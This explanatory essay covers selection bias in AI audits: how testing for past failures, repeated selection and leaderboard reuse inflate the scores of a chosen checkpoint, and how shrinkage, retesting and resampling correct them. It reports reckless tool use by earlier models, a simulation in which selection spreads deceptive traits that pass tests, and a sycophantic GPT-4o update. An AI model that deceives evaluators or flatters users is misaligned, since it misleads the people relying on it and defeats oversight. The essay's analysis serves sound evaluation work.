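Updating the test can introduce a new error. For its audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic told the investigator model to explore continuations of real sessions in which earlier models had behaved recklessly. Anthropic warns in a footnote to the system card that a new model would look better on these scenarios if it behaved just as badly but in different situations.

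Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of situations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 5% of the time. Even if only a tenth of the scenarios come from past failures, the old model fails 14.5% of the test and the new one still fails 5%. The new model therefore appears almost three times as safe, although both misbehave equally often. Each round of patching known failures and then testing for them can produce another such apparent improvement. This error favours the new model, whereas lock-in favours its parent.

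Anthropic thinks the effect was small in this case because its results did not depend much on which model the original sessions came from. The sessions came from Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of Mythos Preview itself, so Anthropic expected any bias to be slight and to favour mainly Sonnet 4.6. The bias would mainly affect the scores for reckless tool use, which these scenarios were designed to provoke.

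### A simulation of selection over generations

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated repeated selection in a population of models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers: a signal, which is how good it looks on an alignment test, and a true value, which may be negative. A belief is deceptive if it looks good and has a negative value. A model's test score F is the average signal of the beliefs that the test activates, and its chance of being copied into the next generation is proportional to

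$$e^{\beta F},$$

where β is the strength of selection.

In the simplest version, signal and value follow a joint normal distribution. With no correlation between them, 35% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, and with perfect correlation none were. The strength of selection, β, hardly affected the deceptive share, which ended between 19% and 21% across all settings. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle faster.

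A second version draws beliefs from three clusters: beliefs that look good and are good, beliefs that look fairly neutral and are nearly neutral, and beliefs that look good but are harmful. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the harmful cluster, an average of 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive across 50 runs. Eicher calls this result troubling, but the 10% includes only beliefs drawn from the harmful cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Some of those come from the neutral cluster, whose average value is only slightly above zero. If the other two clusters are equally common, and signal and value vary independently within each cluster with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1, then 23% to 26% of beliefs already count as deceptive at the start. The deceptive share would then have risen by less than half rather than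 tripled.

The weak effect of β also depends on the design. These versions copy whole models unchanged, so selection can only spread combinations that existed at the start. Model development is closer to a later version with mutation, in which copies gain new beliefs at random. This gave selection many more combinations to choose from, but almost all of the additional gain was in the test score. Strong selection raised the average test score to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation, while average true value fell slightly, from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest.

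Eicher also tried replacing test questions during the simulation, partly to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. Replacing questions alone lowered true value. True value rose clearly, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell most, when the simulation combined new questions with mutation and a growing correlation between signal and value. Eicher did not test these changes in pairs, so the results don't establish which of them mattered. By including a growing correlation, Eicher also assumed that the test improves.

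The simulation contains no language models. Its beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and a model is never ruled out for holding a very harmful belief. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how common deceptive traits will become in real models. The simulation is more useful for showing that repeated selection can raise scores without raising value, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether new variation enters between rounds.

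### Overfitting to a test that nobody trains on

People can also carry information from a test into later models by reacting to its scores. Statisticians call the result adaptive overfitting, because each new attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives the example of Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but their final ranking is based on data not used for the leaderboard. According to the paper, comparing the public and final scores frequently revealed significant overfitting.

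An attacker can use scores alone to beat chance on a test. Suppose the attacker submits 100 lists of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best list will probably get about 54% right. If the attacker flips every answer in the lists that scored below half and then answers each question by majority vote, the combined list will get about 60% right on this test, but still only 50% on new questions. With 1,000 random lists, the best list gets about 55% and the majority vote about 79%. A developer who tests many training changes on one audit and combines all those that seemed to help is doing something similar, although the effects of training changes rarely add up so neatly.

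Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives away less. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. With a margin of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, an entrant can see at most about 50 improvements, however many entries they submit, so they learn little from small fluctuations. For k entries and n test items, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

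$$\left(\frac{\ln k}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of k. No method can do better than the same expression with an exponent of 1/2.

The Ladder stayed nearly unbiased under a deliberate attack that quickly biased the ordinary leaderboard. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later found another attack that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. The Ladder made no significant difference on entries from a real Kaggle competition, because little overfitting had occurred there.

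In most later evidence, ordinary reuse does less harm than the theory allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that checked about a hundred Kaggle competitions against fresh data and found little sign of substantial overfitting, which is better evidence than the examples from 2014. On new test sets built for two heavily used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that differences between the old and new images largely explain these drops. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), about 60% of automated searches for training settings showed no overtuning, meaning that further searching had not replaced a better choice with a worse one.

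These results apply only partly to trait tests. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images with objectively checkable labels, whereas an audit may have a thousand scenarios of a few dozen types. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that a test is harder to overfit when it has many possible labels. Ratings from 1 to 10 allow only ten values, so they offer little of that protection. The instruction experiments, with 16 questions and up to 20 rounds, show how large the overstatement can become when a test is small.

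The theory also defines the true score as the average over an unlimited supply of questions from the same source. That average includes any stable error from the judge or from test awareness, so a leaderboard could be perfectly accurate by Blum and Hardt's definition and still rank a candidate that exploits such errors first.

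## How to estimate and shrink the gap

A developer can remove most of the luck from a winning score by calculation or by running more tests. The warmth example allows a comparison of these methods. Its true levels have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, its random error has a standard deviation of 3, and the highest score among its 20 checkpoints is 76.7.

### Shrinking scores towards the mean

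Shrinkage replaces each score with the trait level expected at that score, which is mean + r × (score − mean). With r at 0.31, a score of 76.7 becomes 72.1. If all the scores are equally noisy, this removes the average effect of luck without changing the ranking. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis produces this kind of adjustment. According to Gelman's *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler used it, and Gelman used it in a paper he co-wrote a year later.

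The developer has to estimate r. The empirical Bayes method does so from the candidates' own scores:

$$\hat r = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the candidates' scores}}.$$

If the estimate is negative, the developer sets it to zero. In the example, the variance of the scores is expected to be 13 and the squared standard error is 9, so r is 0.31. If all candidates answer the same items, the right standard error is that of a candidate's difference from the group average. The ordinary standard error includes luck that all candidates share, so it would make r too low.

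Twenty checkpoints give only a rough estimate of r. About one time in six, their scores will vary less than expected from error alone, and the formula will give an r of zero. In the middle 80% of cases, the estimate falls between 0 and 0.52, which would shrink a score of 76.7 to anywhere from 70.0 to 73.5. A developer can make the estimate more precise by pooling the variances from earlier groups of checkpoints, if the checkpoints within those groups varied about as much.

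Shrinkage also assumes that true levels follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) tested this assumption on the choice of neighbourhoods with high economic mobility in the 50 largest US commuting zones. In simulations fitted to real data, the usual empirical Bayes correction reduced the winners' bias but did not eliminate it. The correction removes all of the bias only when the assumed distribution matches the true one. A developer should therefore shrink a checkpoint's score towards the mean of its sibling checkpoints, since a mean over very different models would describe them badly.

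### Retesting the winner on fresh items

A developer can avoid estimating r by retesting the winner on new items of the same kind and reporting only the new score, which is right on average.

The table compares the estimates for a winner that scored 76.7. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between an estimate and the checkpoint's true level.

| Estimate | Average value | Typical error |
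|---|---|---|
| Original score | 76.7 | 4.9 |
| Shrinkage with r and the mean known | 72.1 | 1.7 |
| Fresh retest of the same size | 72.1 | 3.0 |
| Fresh retest four times as large | 72.1 | 1.5 |
| Shrinkage combined with a same-size retest | 72.1 | 1.5 |

The retest is unbiased but has as much random error as the original test. It would need more than three times as many items to be as accurate as shrinkage with a known r. If the developer must estimate r and the mean from the 20 scores, the typical error of shrinkage rises to about 2.2, still below that of a same-size retest. A retest is safer when there are too few candidates to estimate r, or when their true levels may not be normally distributed.

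Shrinkage and retesting work well together. Here the best combination weights the shrunken estimate 0.76 and the retest 0.24, so a fresh score of 74 would give a combined estimate of 72.5. Averaging the original score with the fresh one would be a mistake, because it would leave half of the selection gap.

The developer also has to report the retest score, whatever it is. Suppose the developer releases the winner only if its retest score is at least 72, and otherwise tries another checkpoint. The winners that pass then average 74.8 on the retest, but their true scores average 72.7, so the retest now has its own selection gap.

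A developer with no budget for new items can use half of the existing items to choose the winner and the other half to score it. Andrews and colleagues point out that the choice then relies on less data, and the final estimate leaves out the half used for choosing. In the warmth example, choosing on half the items lowers the winner's expected true level from 72.1 to 71.6, and the final score has a standard error of 4.2 points.

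### Spending most of the tests on finalists

Retesting only the winner improves the estimate of its score but not the choice of candidate. To improve both, a developer can test every candidate briefly, keep the best few, and use the remaining tests on those. For example, it could test all 20 checkpoints once, test the top four five more times each, and pick the one with the highest average over its six tests.

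| Plan | Tests used | Winner's expected true level | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 once | 20 | 72.1 | 4.7 |
| All 20 twice | 40 | 72.6 | 2.9 |
| All 20 once, top four five more times | 40 | 72.9 | 1.1 |
| All 20 four times | 80 | 73.0 | 1.7 |

The two-stage plan finds a winner nearly as warm as testing every candidate four times would, with half as much testing. It relies on repeated tests having independent errors, so each round needs new items. The remaining gap of 1.1 points comes partly from choosing the finalists in the first round and partly from choosing the winner among them. The developer can remove it by shrinking the final average or by testing the winner once more.

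The short first round keeps the warmest of the 20 checkpoints out of the final four in roughly 40% of cases.

### Resampling corrections

Resampling estimates the gap from the item scores themselves, without assuming a normal distribution. Xu and colleagues developed such a correction for leaderboards. From a benchmark with n tasks, their program repeatedly draws m tasks at random, with replacement, and ranks the models again on each draw. For first place, the correction is

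$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\times \text{average of}\,\big(\text{winner's score on the } m \text{ tasks} - \text{same model's score on all } n \text{ tasks}\big).$$

The difference measures how much luck it takes to win a draw, and the square root scales it down because the full benchmark is less noisy than a draw. Each draw uses fewer tasks than the full benchmark, such as 268 out of 500. An ordinary bootstrap draws 500 tasks and treats small observed leads as more real than they are, so it underestimates the luck.

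Xu and colleagues first checked the method on 14 benchmarks. They randomly split each benchmark in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error across benchmarks from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. Results on small tests were uneven. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, with 25 tasks in each half, the correction reduced the error from 7.8 points to 3.2, while on airline customer service it overshot by 1.6 points.

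They also simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true score, and compared four corrections.

| Correction | Winner's average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Resampling fewer tasks | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeated sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |

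Resampling removed 85% of the average error but only about a fifth of the typical error, because no calculation can remove the noise from one particular model's score. Shrinkage did badly here, probably because a smooth curve fitted to 173 models of very different ability is inaccurate for the few at the top. The result is weak evidence about how well shrinkage works among sibling checkpoints.

Resampling can also overcorrect when there is almost no gap. With two simulated models 10 points apart, the better one nearly always wins and its score is almost unbiased, but resampling still subtracts about 0.2 points.

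### Reporting on a selection procedure

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers searches in which a program generates and tries many prompts for a model, keeps a shortlist, and would normally report the best prompt's score. The paper's method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist and splits a separate set of questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set the weight of each prompt and the other to measure the weighted result. SIREN reports the average, with an interval that allows for chance in both the weighting and the scores.

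SIREN was tested on maths and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four budgets. On average, the best prompt's score exceeded a common reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's estimates came within 0.2 points of the same reference.

The comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule gives a prompt with 40% accuracy only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%, so the reference is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The best prompt's true accuracy may well be higher than that average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the best prompt's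 score was badly inflated in this setting.

A developer that ships one checkpoint needs an estimate for that checkpoint, which a fresh retest gives. Averaging over repeated splits instead estimates how good a model the whole selection procedure tends to produce.

### What changes for trait scores

Both papers study capability benchmarks, mostly tasks with checkable answers. Two of Xu and colleagues' 14 benchmarks use judge models, but those judges rate answer quality, not character. The corrections need several changes before a developer can use them on trait scores.

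Xu and colleagues keep the released responses and the judges' ratings fixed, and say that variation from generating new responses or rerunning judges needs to be assessed separately. This variation can be large in a trait audit, so the developer has to run new conversations and rerun the judges. Otherwise the correction will treat part of the noise as a real difference.

The developer also has to resample whole scenarios, or whole types of scenario, because conversations within them tend to turn out similarly. On a benchmark of telecom support tasks, treating tasks of the same type as a group raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points. The larger figure is very uncertain because that benchmark has only three types. An audit with a dozen or so types would have the same problem, though less severely.

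SIREN's weights also depend on the units of the score. They are nearly equal when accuracy is scored from 0 to 1, but on a ten-point warmth scale the same setting would give a checkpoint 2.7 times the weight of one that scored a point lower. The developer would have to choose a setting that matches how it actually selects checkpoints.

### Intervals that allow for selection

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is too optimistic for a winner. If all candidates have the same true level, the winner's interval contains that level 95% of the time with two candidates, 78% with ten and only 28% with fifty. Andrews and colleagues offer three replacements, which all assume normally distributed errors of known size but assume nothing about the true levels.

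The conditional method relies on the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the winner scored x and the runner-up y, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, then x comes from a normal distribution cut off below y. For any supposed true level μ, the chance that a winner scores at least x is

$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((y-\mu)/\sigma\big)}.$$

The value of μ that makes this chance one half is a corrected estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. The values that make the chance 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% interval. In the warmth example, the runner-up scores about 75.1, and the corrected estimate is 73.8.

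The projection method widens the ordinary interval until it would cover all 20 checkpoints at once. The hybrid method applies the conditional calculation inside a slightly wider projection interval, which prevents extreme results.

| Method | 95% interval for the winner's warmth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring selection | 70.8 to 82.6 |
| Conditional | 55.6 to 82.2 |
| Projection | 67.7 to 85.7 |
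| Shrinkage with r and the mean known | 68.8 to 75.3 |

The ordinary interval contains the true level of a checkpoint with this score about 77% of the time. The conditional interval is very wide because the runner-up is only 1.6 points behind, so a much less warm checkpoint could have won by luck. If the winner were well ahead, the conditional interval would be almost the same as the ordinary one. Shrinkage gives the narrowest interval because it also uses the spread of true levels, so its reliability depends on how accurately that spread is known.

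The difference can matter in real data. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on how offers to match donations affect charitable giving, and their corrected estimates for the best offer fell below the entire ordinary interval. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) provides similar corrections for low-ranked units, whose scores are too low. A developer whose checkpoint came last could apply these corrections before abandoning the training recipe.

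### Near-ties, fewer candidates and a published N

When the top scores are close, a developer can choose not to pick a winner on that trait. In the warmth example, the difference between two scores has a random error of 4.2 points. The winner leads the runner-up by only 1.6 points on average, and about half a point of that lead is real. In Smith and Winkler's corrected table, when the true values of three options are spaced 0.4 standard deviations of the error apart, the best option gets the highest estimate only half the time.

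Xu and colleagues use their resamples to group models into tiers. For each model, they find the range of ranks that contains at least 80% of its results, and they put models with overlapping ranges in the same tier. On SWE-bench Verified, this puts 13 of 173 models in the top tier. Raising the threshold to 99% increases that to 29, so the developer should choose the threshold before seeing the scores.

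A team can choose between tied checkpoints on other grounds, such as honesty or cost. In the warmth example, picking any of the top five lowers expected true warmth from 72.1 to 71.3 and the selection gap from 4.7 to 3.0. If the team uses a second trait score to break the tie, that score has a selection gap too.

Comparing fewer candidates also reduces the gap, and the developer can use the saved tests to retest the remaining candidates. With 20 tests, the developer can test 20 checkpoints once or five checkpoints four times each. Testing five instead of 20 reduces the gap from 4.7 to 1.0, while the winner's expected true warmth falls only from 72.1 to 71.9. The smaller pool is also less likely to contain a rare candidate that exploits the test. The developer has to drop the other 15 checkpoints before looking at their trait scores, or they still count as part of the pool.

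Readers outside the company can make a correction themselves if it publishes N along with two other figures. The formula for the gap is equivalent to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{(\text{standard error})^2}{\mathrm{SD(score)}}\times m(N),$$

which gives 9/3.61 × 1.87, or 4.7, in the example. A reader who doesn't know how much the scores varied can use the standard error times m(N) as an upper limit, here 5.6 points. Both calculations assume independent candidates, and N has to include every checkpoint, prompt and rerun that could have won.

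### The error that every correction misses

All of these methods estimate what the winner would score on average if the developer repeated the test many times. That average includes stable error, B, so the corrected score does too. In the earlier example, where T and B each have a variance of 4 and E has a variance of 1, only 2.5 points of the winner's 5.6-point lead are real, but a retest would still give a lead of about 5.0, twice the true one. Shrinkage gives the same result because the empirical Bayes formula subtracts only the random variance, which puts r at 1 − 1/9, or 0.89.

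Using more items makes this worse in one respect, because it narrows every interval around the wrong value and makes the developer more confident without bringing the estimate closer to the truth. Xu and colleagues make the related point that their own method's relevance to deployment depends on how representative the benchmark is and what its score means.

To expose stable error, a developer needs a second measure with different faults. If judges prefer a certain prose style, ratings from another judge with the same taste won't help, but records of how the model treats people in real use might. Suppose the second measure is on the same scale and its errors have nothing to do with those of the audit. Across candidates, the two measures then vary together only because of the trait, so

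$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{audit},\ \text{second measure})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{audit})}.$$

In the example, this gives 4/9, or 0.44, and shrinks the winner's lead to the correct 2.5 points. With 20 candidates, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, so the developer would need data from many more checkpoints to rely on it. Any fault the two measures share raises the estimate again.

Evidence from real use also has faults. Users' ratings seemed to support the GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic, because people often like flattery. Monitoring only shows how a model behaved with the people who happened to use it, who are mostly employees before release. Still, monitoring revealed behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview that a day of testing had missed, which suggests that monitoring and audits have different faults.

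If the developer also uses the second measure to choose a model, that measure will overstate the winner's trait too. Suppose both measures in the example have the same error variances, and the developer picks the candidate with the highest average of the two. The winner's true lead rises from 2.5 points to 2.9, but its expected lead on each measure is now 4.8 points, so the second measure no longer gives an independent check. If the developer had used the second measure only to evaluate the winner, the model would have been slightly worse, but the estimate would have been unbiased. To get both the better model and an unbiased estimate, the developer needs a third measure that plays no part in selection.

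### What the corrections cost

Requiring a minimum corrected score rejects many good candidates. Suppose a developer wants an expected true warmth of at least 73 and has tested each checkpoint once. After shrinkage, a checkpoint must have scored at least 79.8 to qualify, and about 97% of checkpoints whose true warmth is at least 73 fail. With four tests each, the required score falls to 74.7, but about 70% of the good checkpoints still fail. This problem doesn't arise when a developer only wants to pick the best candidate, because shrinkage doesn't change their order.

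New items take time to write, and the developer can't reuse them as fresh items once their results have influenced a choice or the next round of training. A retest delays the release by as long as the audit takes. Observing real use takes even longer and requires releasing the checkpoint first, at least to a small group, so the checkpoint may do harm before the observation is finished.
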